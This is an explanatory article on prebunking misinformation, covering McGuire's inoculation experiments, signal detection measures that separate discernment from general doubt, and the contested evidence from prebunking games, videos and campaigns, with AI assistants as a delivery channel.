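# AI-delivered prebunking and the risk of state persuasion

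## What prebunking is and where it came from

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or manipulative technique, and refuting it, before they encounter it. A message that does this is called a prebunk. Prebunking is one of several ways to counter misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims, whether or not they are intended to deceive. The psychologist William McGuire developed the underlying theory in the early 1960s. Since about 2017, researchers, technology companies and governments have applied it to online falsehoods through short texts, videos and games. AI assistants can now write a prebunk in minutes and deliver it in conversation.

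Suppose a public health agency expects a rumour next week that a batch of vaccine on its way to clinics is contaminated, but has tested the batch and found nothing wrong. It could wait for the rumour and then correct it, or it could have an AI assistant warn every user today. Whether it should give the warning depends partly on whether doing so would help people judge the rumour or only make them doubt whatever they hear about vaccines. It also depends on politics, because a government that can warn millions of people off a false claim can use the same means to discredit a true one.

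### A defence against enemy persuasion

After the Korean War ended in 1953, 21 American prisoners of war chose to move to communist China instead of going home. Many Americans assumed that the Chinese had "brainwashed" them. According to the Pulitzer Center's *You Won't Believe This* (2024), a feature article on the field, experts called for young people to learn more about American ideals at home, in school and in the Army. McGuire disagreed. He thought that soldiers who had never heard a serious argument against their own side would be unable to resist one, much as a person from a germ-free environment looks healthy but falls ill at the first exposure. More praise of America would leave that weakness in place. His remedy, known as inoculation theory, was to show people the opposing arguments in a weak form and refute them, so that they would resist the full arguments later.

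The scare had little basis. A reviewer of *Foolproof* (2023), by the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden, notes in *Boston Review* that the 21 made up about half a percent of the prisoners, and that many of them probably feared a court martial at home for collaborating with their captors. Accounts also differ on which war prompted the worry. *Inoculation Theory and Misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2021), a report for a NATO communications centre, places it in the Vietnam War, but McGuire had published results by 1961, before American combat units arrived in Vietnam.

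Whichever war it was, the starting point was a government that wanted its soldiers to keep certain beliefs and an enemy that wanted to change them. The US Army's interest in this kind of psychology also went beyond defence. Holmes (1969) wrote *A Plan for the Study of Influence Processes in Military Organizations*, a staff paper that answered an Army request for research but did not state official policy. He wrote that the Army should worry about enemy propaganda, but he also described the request more bluntly, saying the Army wanted to know "how best to control attitudes".

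### McGuire's experiments

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested his idea on 168 students at the University of Illinois. He needed beliefs the students had never heard attacked, so he chose four "cultural truisms" about health. The truisms were that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, that everyone should see a doctor once a year, that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray for tuberculosis, and that penicillin had, almost without exception, been of great benefit to mankind. The students thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic ability for selecting government officials. They read essays of about 600 words, underlined the main points, and then rated their beliefs on a scale from 1 to 15.

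Some essays attacked a truism and others defended it. Of the defences, supportive essays gave reasons for the belief, while refutational essays raised two objections and answered them. These were the averages when the defence came before the attack.

| What the students read | Mean belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive essay, then attack | 10.54 |
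| Refutation, then attack with the same arguments | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack with new arguments | 9.96 |
| Refutation and supportive essay, then attack with new arguments | 11.25 |

Reasons in favour of a belief gave almost no protection alone. A refutation alone kept belief close to its starting level, but only if the attack used objections the students had already seen answered. Against new objections, it didn't help unless it was paired with a supportive essay. In McGuire's earlier experiments, which left two days or a week between defence and attack, refutations had protected against new objections as well. He guessed that the shock of hearing objections makes people look for reasons for their belief, which takes time because they have never had to defend it.

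Nobody directly repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment for some sixty years. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) did so with 679 students at three Dutch universities, using two truisms, one on antibiotics and one on investment in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, by 2.22 among students who had read no defence, and by 2.40 among those who had read only supportive arguments. Inoculation cut the loss by a little over a third compared with no defence. Most of that reduction came from the education essays. For antibiotics, where the team reused McGuire's texts, inoculated students did not differ reliably from students without any defence.

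### The parts of a prebunk

Modern prebunks keep the core of McGuire's method. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, describes two parts: a warning that people may try to manipulate you by saying X, and a statement that X is untrue because of Y. The underlying theory has a few more steps, which the vaccine rumour can illustrate.

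A prebunk starts with forewarning, which tells people that an attempt to persuade or mislead them is coming. For example, an assistant might tell the user that a story about contaminated vaccine will probably circulate next week. The warning is meant to motivate the user to prepare a defence, because people who think a belief is safe see no reason to prepare one. Psychologists call the feeling it should produce "threat", which *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, a review of the health research, defines as the recognition that one's present position is vulnerable. *Vaccination against misinformation* presents the standard account, in which threat is necessary for resistance but does not produce it without a refutation.

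The next part is the weakened dose, a brief version of the false claim. For example, the assistant might mention that some posts will show a photograph of a cloudy vial. The dose has to be strong enough to provoke a reply but too weak to convince anyone. Repetition makes claims feel truer, so van der Linden and colleagues advise repeating a falsehood only alongside a correction, and giving the correction more prominence. The prebunk also introduces the rumour to users who would never otherwise have heard it. McGuire's students who read a refutation but no attack averaged 11.30, compared with 12.44 for students who read nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but it provides no evidence that a prebunk strengthens a belief nobody has yet attacked.

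The refutation then explains that the claim is wrong because the agency tested the batch and the liquid in this vaccine is normally cloudy. Judging by McGuire's figures, this step produces much of prebunking's effect, and it works best when it answers the exact argument people encounter later.

The next step is practice, which many prebunks leave out. Users rehearse a defence when they have to answer the rumour in their own words, for example in reply to a friend who has forwarded the photograph, rather than just read a rebuttal. In McGuire's first experiment, some students wrote essays and others read them, although Fransen and colleagues report that the two versions gave the same results.

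People who have seen a prebunk should then be more resistant to the full-strength claim. Researchers measure this resistance by comparing how much the claim changes the views of people with and without the prebunk. The resistance fades, but van der Linden and colleagues cite studies in which people kept rating misinformation as less reliable for at least a week, and for three months or more with short reminders, called booster shots.

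### Before the claim or after it

Debunking, by contrast, corrects a false claim after people have seen it. It works only partly, because people who have accepted a falsehood often keep relying on it after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Van der Linden and colleagues add that corrections often don't reach the people who saw the original claim, that people forget corrections, and that checking claims one by one takes longer than inventing them. These are the main reasons for prebunking.

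McGuire's own data do not show that earlier refutation is better. Belief stood at 12.31 when the refutation came after the attack and 12.16 when it came before. He had predicted that late defences would work better for truisms, because the attack would jolt people into paying attention. But everything happened in one sitting, so the comparison is weak evidence of what people remember weeks later.

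Prebunking also requires an agency to guess which claim will spread. If it guesses wrong, it spreads a rumour that nobody else was spreading. In a large population, some users will already have seen the photograph by the time the assistant delivers its message, so the same message will be a debunk for them and a prebunk for the rest.

### Kinds of prebunk

An issue-based prebunk refutes one specific claim in advance, as the vaccine warning does. The best-known modern example concerns climate change. McGuire had expected inoculation to work only for beliefs that nobody had challenged, but van der Linden thought this was a mistake. He and his colleagues ran an online study with more than 2,000 people, who estimated on average that 70% of scientists accept human-caused climate change. Participants raised their estimates when told that the figure is 97%, but a petition against the consensus with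 more than 31,000 supposed signatures cancelled the increase. When participants were warned beforehand, the average ended at about 84%, according to the Pulitzer Center. The detailed version of the warning explained the petition's flaws, such as the inclusion of Charles Darwin among the signatories.

A technique-based prebunk teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation, such as scapegoating, in any claim. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker were among the first to try this approach, in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017). A later example, a 90-second video, covers false dichotomies, arguments that present two options as if there were no others. Van der Linden describes the video in an extract from *Foolproof* on the website of CREST, a British centre for security research. It shows a scene from *Star Wars* in which Anakin Skywalker tells his mentor that anyone who is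 not with him is his enemy, and then the narrator explains the fallacy. Viewers should then be able to spot the same fallacy in a post about immigration or vaccines.

Technique-based prebunks have moved somewhat away from McGuire's method, which gave people material for defending a particular belief. A video on false dichotomies, for example, trains people to notice a suspicious style of argument instead. Fransen and colleagues regard these as different processes and point out that someone may recognise a message as misleading and still be influenced by it. McGuire's results, and their replication, are therefore evidence for issue-based prebunks and only indirectly for technique-based ones.

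Prebunks also vary in how actively people take part. Passive prebunks give people the counterarguments in a text or a video, while active ones have people produce arguments or make decisions themselves. In the browser game *Bad News*, for instance, the player builds a career as a fake-news tycoon and learns a manipulation technique at each of six levels. A conversation with an AI assistant is passive if the assistant recites the refutation and active if it first asks how the user would answer the rumour.

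### Why the mechanism does not favour truth

The steps above do not require the protected belief to be true. At the end of his experiment, McGuire had the students told that the messages had been written "strictly for propaganda purposes, without any necessary regard for the evidence". One objection to the truism about penicillin was the correct warning that antibiotics lead to deadly resistant strains of bacteria, and students who read the refutation were less easily persuaded by it.

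Fransen and colleagues tested all four truisms on 56 students, and none drew enough agreement to count as a truism today. According to *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, the original theory assumes that people's initial beliefs are accurate. Whoever writes the prebunk makes that assumption. The method can also serve partisan purposes. During the 1988 US presidential election, researchers wrote inoculation messages against the Republican charge that the Democratic candidate was soft on crime.

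If the agency's tests had missed real contamination in the vaccine, the warning, the weak version of the story, the refutation and the rehearsal would all work as before, and users would be slower to believe the first honest reports. Such a warning comes close to what philosophers call evidential preemption, which is telling people in advance that they will hear contrary evidence so that they discount it when it comes.

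Roozenbeek and van der Linden argue that technique-based prebunks avoid the question of what counts as a fact and so may look less biased than a fact-check. Critics reply that honest sources also use emotional language and attack their opponents, so this training could make people distrust accurate news.

### Who prebunks now, and what an assistant adds

Researchers, platforms and governments all produce prebunks, often together. Jigsaw, a research unit at Google, developed the *Star Wars* video with academics and has shown such videos to tens of millions of people as YouTube advertisements. Van der Linden says a later campaign in Germany reached more than half the population. The UK Cabinet Office helped develop *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation, and a unit of the US State Department helped with *Harmony Square*, a game about political polarisation. Roozenbeek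 and van der Linden list Jigsaw and a British government programme among the funders of their research.

Researchers moved from prebunking individual claims to prebunking manipulation techniques largely because nobody could write and distribute a prebunk for every falsehood online. A language model can draft one on request. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how susceptible language models are to misinformation, used a prompt that asks for an inoculation message and adds only that it should be "clear, specific, and compact". An AI assistant can also reach people who would never choose to play a game about propaganda. Van der Linden and colleagues count this need to opt in among the main limits of prebunking. The assistant can ask which version of a rumour a user has heard, answer that version, and then let the user practise a reply.

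Easily produced issue-based prebunks bring back a problem that technique-based ones partly avoid, which is that someone has to decide whether each claim is false. In the vaccine case, the agency whose own tests are in question makes that decision.

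## How to tell better judgement from more doubt

Suppose the health agency's assistant delivers its vaccine warning, and a week later fewer users believe the rumour than would have without it. The warning may have improved their discernment, the ability to tell true items from false ones, or shifted their response bias, the general readiness to call items false whether or not they are true. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate the two.

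Signal detection theory came out of work on radar. The John Templeton Foundation traces it to a 1947 memorandum by the mathematician Jess Marcum for the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. A radar operator has to decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft or static. An operator who reports every blip will never miss an aircraft but will raise constant false alarms. One who waits for certainty will miss some aircraft, yet both may be equally good at telling aircraft from static. Psychologists later found the same pattern in many kinds of judgement. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

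### Hits, false alarms and where people draw the line

When people read news items and call each one true or false, the hit rate, H, is the share of false items they call false. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of true items they call false.

The theory assumes that every item gives the reader some impression of how false it is. On a graph of how often each strength of impression occurs, the true items form one bell-shaped hump and the false items form another, further towards "seems false". The humps overlap because some true stories sound odd and some false ones sound plausible. Readers draw a line, called the response criterion, somewhere on the scale and call everything beyond it false. If they move the line to catch more false items, they also label more true ones false. H can rise without F rising only if the humps move apart.

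Two formulas turn H and F into measures of discernment and response bias:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for a bell curve's spread. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion. The distance between the centres of the two humps is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures discernment, and a person who is only guessing scores 0. The position of the line relative to the point where the humps cross is c. It is positive when people are reluctant to call items false and negative when they are quick to do so, so general scepticism appears as a fall in c.

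Some papers, including *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023), define a hit as a true item called true. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so in those papers a rise in the bias measure means more doubt.

### Two messages that look equally good

In a hypothetical trial, people who see no message judge 60% of false items and 20% of true items to be false. Others see message A or message B before judging the items.

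| | No message | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False items called false (H) | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| True items called false (F) | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| z(H) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.55 | −0.84 |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Message A leaves d′ at about 1.1, so its readers catch more false items only because they have become more willing to call any item false. Message B raises d′ to about 1.4, so its readers have become better at telling true items from false ones.

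After message B, c also falls, even though readers doubt no more true items than before. It falls because false items now seem more false to them, which moves the crossing point of the humps while the readers' line stays where it was. For this reason, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn that a change in a bias measure does not prove that people have moved their line. What happened is easier to see from the two rates, H and F.

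The same difference can be shown on a graph with F along the bottom and H up the side. Someone who grows steadily more suspicious starts by calling nothing false, when both rates are 0%, and ends by calling everything false, when both are 100%. The path between those points is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing produces a straight diagonal. Better discernment bows the curve towards the top left corner, where a person would catch every false item and doubt no true one. Message A moves people along the curve they were already on, while message B moves them to a higher one.

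The area under the curve, or AUC, measures discernment as a number from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. It is how often people would pick out the false item if they saw it side by side with a true one. In the example, they would do so 78% of the time with no message or with message A, and 84% of the time with message B.

Those percentages, like d′, depend on the assumption that both humps are bell-shaped and equally wide. Researchers can avoid the assumption by asking for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. On a seven-point scale, they first count only the most doubtful rating as "false", then the two most doubtful, and so on. Each cut-off gives a pair of rates, and together the pairs trace the curve.

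### What more doubt costs in an ordinary feed

Most of what people read is true. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items in a feed are false. People who have seen no message catch 30 of the false items and wrongly doubt 190 of the 950 true ones. After message A, they catch five or six more false items but doubt about 86 more true ones, or roughly 16 for each extra false item caught. After message B, they catch the same number of extra false items and doubt no additional true ones.

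Trials can hide this harm, because they often show people a far higher share of false items than a feed would. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, had people rate six false headlines and two true ones at a time, a mix they took from an earlier study. In a set like that, where 75% of the items are false, message A would seem to do more good than harm. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, it reduces total mistakes only when more than 45% of the items are false.

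The two mistakes need not matter equally. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in Iran poisoned themselves by drinking alcohol-based disinfectant because they believed it would protect them. An agency might accept a lot of extra doubt to stop a rumour like that. But disbelieving a true report can also be dangerous, for example if it leads someone to refuse a vaccine that works. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to state, before collecting data, how they weigh the two mistakes. They also point out that some disinformation campaigns may aim to spread general distrust, in which case a message like A would help the campaign it was meant to counter.

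The people in the invented trial are also more trusting than the participants in real ones. Without a message, they judge 80% of true items correctly but only 60% of false ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Those participants told true news from false well, but unlike the people in the invented trial, they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A message like A would push people like these further towards judging true news to be false, which they already tend to do.

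### Why a test needs true items

Messages A and B both raise the hit rate from 60% to 71%. A trial that used only false items would record the same 11-point gain for each and would not show which message had improved anyone's judgement. In *Good News about Bad News* (2020), for example, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden used 18 fake headlines to measure the effect of the *Bad News* game. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, the team also collected ratings of true items but did not report them.

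*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022) reports a test of the short technique videos on YouTube that had the same problem. Viewers read a manipulative statement and chose the technique it used from a list. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object that every statement in the test was manipulative, so the test could not show whether the videos had led viewers to see manipulation everywhere.

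### Why the discernment gap can mislead

Many researchers include true items and calculate the discernment gap, which is the mean belief rating of true items minus that of false items. If belief in both falls equally, the gap stays the same, so using it seems to keep researchers from mistaking general scepticism for better judgement.

It guards against this only partly, because people can change how they use a rating scale without changing their opinion of what they are rating. Higham learned this as a lecturer when he moved from Canada, where undergraduate essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where about 62% is more typical. He had to re-mark his first batch lower, but his view of which essays were good and which were poor did not change.

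Higham and colleagues showed how much this can matter by modelling people who rate items from 1 to 7. They kept the humps for true and false items one standard deviation apart, so discernment never changed, and changed only the lines between one rating and the next. When people used the whole scale, the gap in ratings between true and false items was 0.997. When they demanded more evidence before giving a high rating, it rose to 1.184. When they gave mostly 1s and 7s, it reached 2.180. The AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three cases.

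In the second case, the average rating fell by about 1.75 points for true items and about 1.94 for false items. A researcher looking at the gap between true and false ratings would conclude that the message had caused some general doubt but also improved discernment, even though in the model it had only made people stricter.

Guay and colleagues nevertheless recommend the gap as the main outcome, provided that researchers then examine true and false items separately. Doing so would show that message A reduces belief in true items. It would not show whether a wider gap came from better judgement or from a different use of the scale, so a trial also needs the AUC or d′. The choice of measure has mattered in practice. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded from such measures that prebunking games mainly increase doubt. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against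 Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied the same theory to a larger set of experiments and concluded that prebunking improves discernment.

### Judging truth and judging manipulation

All of this also applies when people judge whether an item is manipulative, but a hit then means correctly calling an item manipulative rather than correctly calling it false. A calm post reporting that inspectors found contaminated vaccine at three clinics could be false yet contain no manipulative language. An alarming post about a child who died of measles could be true, so a reader might be right to call it manipulative but wrong to disbelieve it.

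Trials of technique-based prebunks often measure only how manipulative people find a message. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, people rated the manipulativeness of headlines predicting climate catastrophe and of standard climate headlines on a scale from 1 to 7. The prebunk raised the average rating for doom headlines from 4.40 to 5.34 and left the rating for standard headlines almost unchanged (3.31 without it, 3.33 with it). This resembles message B, but it does not show that anyone's beliefs about the climate became more accurate.

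*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* uses a stricter design. The researchers wrote a manipulative and a neutral version of each news story and showed each participant one of them at random, so the topic cannot explain a difference in ratings. But because both versions convey the same message, the design cannot measure whether people get better at judging truth.

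*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies, with 7,286 participants, that measured how well people recognised emotional manipulation and how well they told true headlines from false ones. A video about emotional manipulation improved the first judgement but not the second. The second improved only when the researchers paired the video with a prompt to think about accuracy, and the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines. A trial therefore cannot measure one judgement and infer the other.

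### What a trial must report

A trial that claims a prebunk improves judgement should report at least the following.

- **Results for true and false items separately.** These should come from people who received the prebunk and from a randomly chosen control group. Seabrooke and colleagues note that people may answer differently the second time simply because they are tired or have had practice. If people see different items before and after the prebunk, researchers should also swap the two sets for half the participants, in case one set is easier.
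- **Discernment and response bias as separate measures.** The AUC or d′ can serve for discernment, and c or an equivalent for bias.
- **The number of items and how hard they were.** With only two true items, a person's false alarm rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and d′ breaks down at the extremes because z(0%) and z(100%) are infinite. The true items should also be about as uncertain as the false ones. In the first large study of *Bad News*, the true headlines were so well known that their ratings were already near the top of the scale before anyone played.
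- **Whether the items suited the participants' own views.** People accept claims that fit their beliefs more readily than claims that do not. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, therefore call for true and false items of both kinds, since a prebunk could otherwise strengthen this bias unnoticed.
- **The question people answered.** Readers need to know whether participants judged truth or manipulativeness.
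- **The expected effect where most items are true.** Researchers should apply their hit and false alarm rates to a realistic mix and say how many true items people would doubt for each extra false one they caught.

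## Whether prebunking made by people improves discernment

Few trials of prebunking meet all of these standards, and the ones that come closest have conflicting results. Much of the debate is about two browser games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, the second of which is about COVID-19. *Bad News* has been played by more than a million people and covers six manipulation techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. In a typical trial, people rate how reliable some posts are, play either a prebunking game or an unrelated one such as Tetris, and then rate posts again. Those who play the prebunking game usually trust false posts less the second time, and for several years researchers took this as evidence that the games worked.

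### The case that the games only add doubt

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed data from earlier trials, drawing ROC curves from people's ratings before and after playing. Neither game improved discernment when the true and false items were comparable. Players had become more willing to call any item false.

Seabrooke and colleagues list the results for *Bad News* one experiment at a time. The figures below are effect sizes (d), meaning the change in the average score divided by the usual spread in people's scores. This d is different from d′, which measures discernment. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change, and two figures in a cell are for two different sets of headlines.

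| Experiment | Participants | Players' gain in discernment | Players' increase in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online players, 2019 | about 14,200 | 0.17* | 0.40* |
| Basol and colleagues, 2020 | 198 | 0.09 | 0.47* |
| Paid participants, 2021, first experiment | 118 | 0.12 | 1.40* |
| Paid participants, 2021, second experiment | 110 | 0.20 | 0.87* |
| Online players, 2021 | 480 | 0.16 / 0.07 | 0.39* / 0.07 |
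| Online players, 2022, first experiment | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37* |
| Online players, 2022, second experiment | 968 | 0.13* / 0.05 | 0.19* / −0.08 |
| Adults in India, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45* | 0.15* |

In most rows, doubt grew by much more than discernment. The game did not cause all of that growth, because people can become stricter simply by rating posts a second time. In the first 2021 experiment, doubt rose by 0.55 in the control group and by far more among players.

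The developers had seen signs of this. In a supplement to one trial of the game, Maertens (2020) reported that the average rating 58 players gave to real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30. In a footnote, Maertens attributes the drop to the particular items and the trial's design, warns that the measure was unreliable because it used so few items, and cites a related study in which ratings of real news rose. That is a fair reason to distrust the drop, but a trial with too few real news items also cannot show that discernment improved.

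The gains in 2019 and 2023, which look like exceptions, each have another possible explanation. In the 2019 trial, many people already knew the true headlines, so a player who had grown more suspicious in general would still have believed them. In the 2023 trial, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues checked this by running a similar trial with 150 Indian participants and swapping the order of the two sets for half of them. They found no significant change in discernment or response bias. Among participants who saw the headlines in the original order, doubt rose but discernment did not. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.3, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

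*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports further evidence from four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada. Each team repeated the experiment by Basol and colleagues with posts adapted for Canadians. They used eight true posts instead of three, alongside 24 false ones, and asked whether posts were true or accurate, not whether they were reliable. In all, 353 students played either *Bad News* or Tetris.

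All four teams reproduced the original finding that the game lowers belief in false posts. Players' belief in false posts fell by 0.58, but their belief in true posts also fell, by 0.51. Discernment, measured by the area under the ROC curve, did not change, and in a Bayesian test the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on discernment than if it had one. One team found a larger fall for false posts than for true ones (0.64 against 0.36), but the other three found no reliable difference. Graham and colleagues also concede that players may have changed how they used the rating scale rather than what they believed.

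Other kinds of warning have had the same side effect. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones. None of these three is a prebunking game, so the result applies to prebunking only indirectly, but it suggests that any reminder that misinformation is common may make people warier of everything.

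### The reply

Simchon and colleagues answered with a much larger analysis. They fitted one statistical model to data from 33 prebunking experiments with 37,025 participants, using signal detection theory as the critics had. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and neither made people more sceptical overall. Two of the paper's five authors, Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, had helped to develop prebunks of this kind.

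In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article on the dispute, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford praises the team for sharing its data and code and for registering its plans in advance. He writes that the analysis moved him back towards thinking that prebunking works. His one reservation is that all the data came from the same extended research group. If the group's experiments share a flaw, adding more of them does not remove it. For example, if the false items have clear but unrealistic signs of being false, people could learn to spot false items written by researchers without getting better at judging real news. Stafford therefore argues that 33 similar experiments should not count 33 times as much as one contrary result from another laboratory.

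The two sides' findings on discernment are more compatible than they look. Every figure in the discernment column of the table above is positive, though most are too small to distinguish from chance in a single experiment. Pooling the data can make a small but consistent effect clear. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled an earlier set of studies and found an average gain of 0.20. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen a prebunk would outscore a randomly chosen person who had not about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if prebunking had no effect.

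The findings on doubt are harder to reconcile. People rate posts more strictly the second time, and comparing players with a control group removes this effect. That may explain part of the difference, but not the Canadian result, because those teams also used control groups.

Pennycook and colleagues found that a prebunking video improved judgements of truth only alongside an accuracy prompt, which also limits what can be concluded from the pooled result. Their team included Lewandowsky and Beth Goldberg of Jigsaw, which has funded and distributed many of the videos, so the result did not come from hostile critics. A likely explanation is that the video gave people a reason to distrust some posts, while the prompt reminded them to work out what was true. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found a similarly narrow benefit. A prebunk focused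 on accuracy made people slightly better at spotting false statements that favoured delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11), but it made no meaningful difference to how they judged true statements on either side or false statements in favour of action.

### What the large campaigns measured

Companies and researchers have shown prebunking videos to large audiences. Jigsaw and Moonshot, a non-profit that works on online harms, made three videos for the 2024 European elections. They covered scapegoating, taking information out of context, and discrediting people with personal attacks. The campaign reached more than 120 million YouTube users, and Google's own surveys on the platform found an average improvement of 1.53%.

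About three months after the vote, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test, reported in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*. They analysed answers from 19,735 people aged 45 or over who were paid to take part through a survey company, after excluding another 7,792 who failed attention checks. Participants watched either one of the videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career, and then judged a series of posts.

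Each manipulative post in the test had an honest counterpart on the same topic. For instance, one post blamed teenagers' online shopping addiction for the failure of local businesses, while its counterpart gave the percentage of Americans with a shopping addiction. People who had watched a 50-second video rated the manipulative posts as slightly more manipulative than the control group did, by roughly 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and rated the honest posts the same. On this measure, the videos improved discernment a little. The team tested 20-second versions only in France, Germany and Italy, and only the one on discrediting had this effect. When the team analysed each country separately, it found improvement in only five of the 12.

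Participants also chose which of three techniques each post used, or "none of the above". All the videos, long and short, made people better at naming the technique in manipulative posts. They also made people worse at recognising that honest posts used none, with effects between 0.09 and 0.24. Biddlestone and colleagues label each of these declines "Backfired" in their summary of results.

Their paper nevertheless reports that "technique discernment" improved, by as much as 0.38. The name is misleading. The score is the percentage of manipulative posts that people judged correctly minus the percentage of honest posts they judged correctly. Someone who judged every post correctly would score 0, while someone who saw scapegoating in every post would score 100. The 0.38 combines a gain of 0.36 on manipulative posts with a loss of 0.20 on honest ones, and the loss raises the score.

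Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers on the list may have confused people who had just learned about a single technique. They also warn that their measures for honest posts were not very reliable. But the control group chose from the same list, so the list could explain the difference only if the videos made it more confusing. People who had watched any of the videos were more willing to share honest posts, which is evidence against a general loss of trust. The long scapegoating video also made its viewers slightly more willing to share posts that used scapegoating.

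In a field study on Instagram, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. They later asked some users one two-choice question about an invented headline. Of those who had watched the video, 60% correctly identified emotional manipulation, compared with 38% of the control group, a difference of 21 percentage points.

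That result comes from a small fraction of the people the advertisement reached. The team followed up only the 45,285 users who had watched at least half of the video, and 403 of them answered, about one for every 930 people reached. Another 403 answers came from the control group, which the team formed from users born in April, July or October. Birth month is a reasonable substitute for random assignment, but the treated group had also chosen to keep watching a video about manipulation, and the control group was not selected that way. Some of the 21 points may therefore reflect differences between the people in the two groups rather than the effect of the video.

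The campaign also did not ask about a headline without emotional manipulation, so a viewer who had come to see manipulation in every headline would have answered correctly. The team acknowledges that Instagram allows only one question with two answers, and relies on other research for its view that prebunking does not cause undue scepticism. The campaign showed that a prebunk can reach a large audience cheaply, at $8.25 per thousand showings, but it could not measure discernment.

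The Instagram team also counted clicks on a link to learn more about prebunking, which were about three times as common in the treated group (0.31% of showings) as in the control group (0.11%). But neither this study nor the European survey observed what people later posted or shared. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tried to measure this on Twitter, now called X. They aimed advertisements containing either a prebunking video or an unrelated one at 967,640 users, then examined those users' posts. They found no meaningful change in emotional language or in links to unreliable sites. Because of how the platform matched advertisements to accounts, only about 7.5% of the users had probably seen a video, so the trial could hardly have detected an effect. They could also get significant results in opposite directions by choosing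 different periods to analyse, so any field study that did not fix the period in advance calls for caution.

### Distrusting a source without resisting its claims

A prebunk can also warn people about a source. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning meant to lower trust in AI-written information. In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, participants read a misleading AI-written article. The article influenced their reasoning regardless of whether they believed a person or an AI had written it.

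The warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the article they read. A short disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading had no effect either. A debunk that corrected the article's content reduced its influence, and adding the warning to the debunk removed that influence entirely.

This fits McGuire's finding that a refutation protects best when it answers the argument people later meet. The warning about AI gave people a reason to distrust a whole class of text but no way to answer the particular claim they were reading. It presumably would have made them trust accurate AI-written text less too. The health agency in the vaccine example would do much better to tell people that it had tested the batch and why the liquid looks cloudy than to tell them to be wary of anonymous posts.

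The result also favours debunking (correction after the fact) over prebunking, but other comparisons of the two are mixed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite one study in which debunking improved discernment more and another in which prebunking did.

### Honest posts that look manipulative

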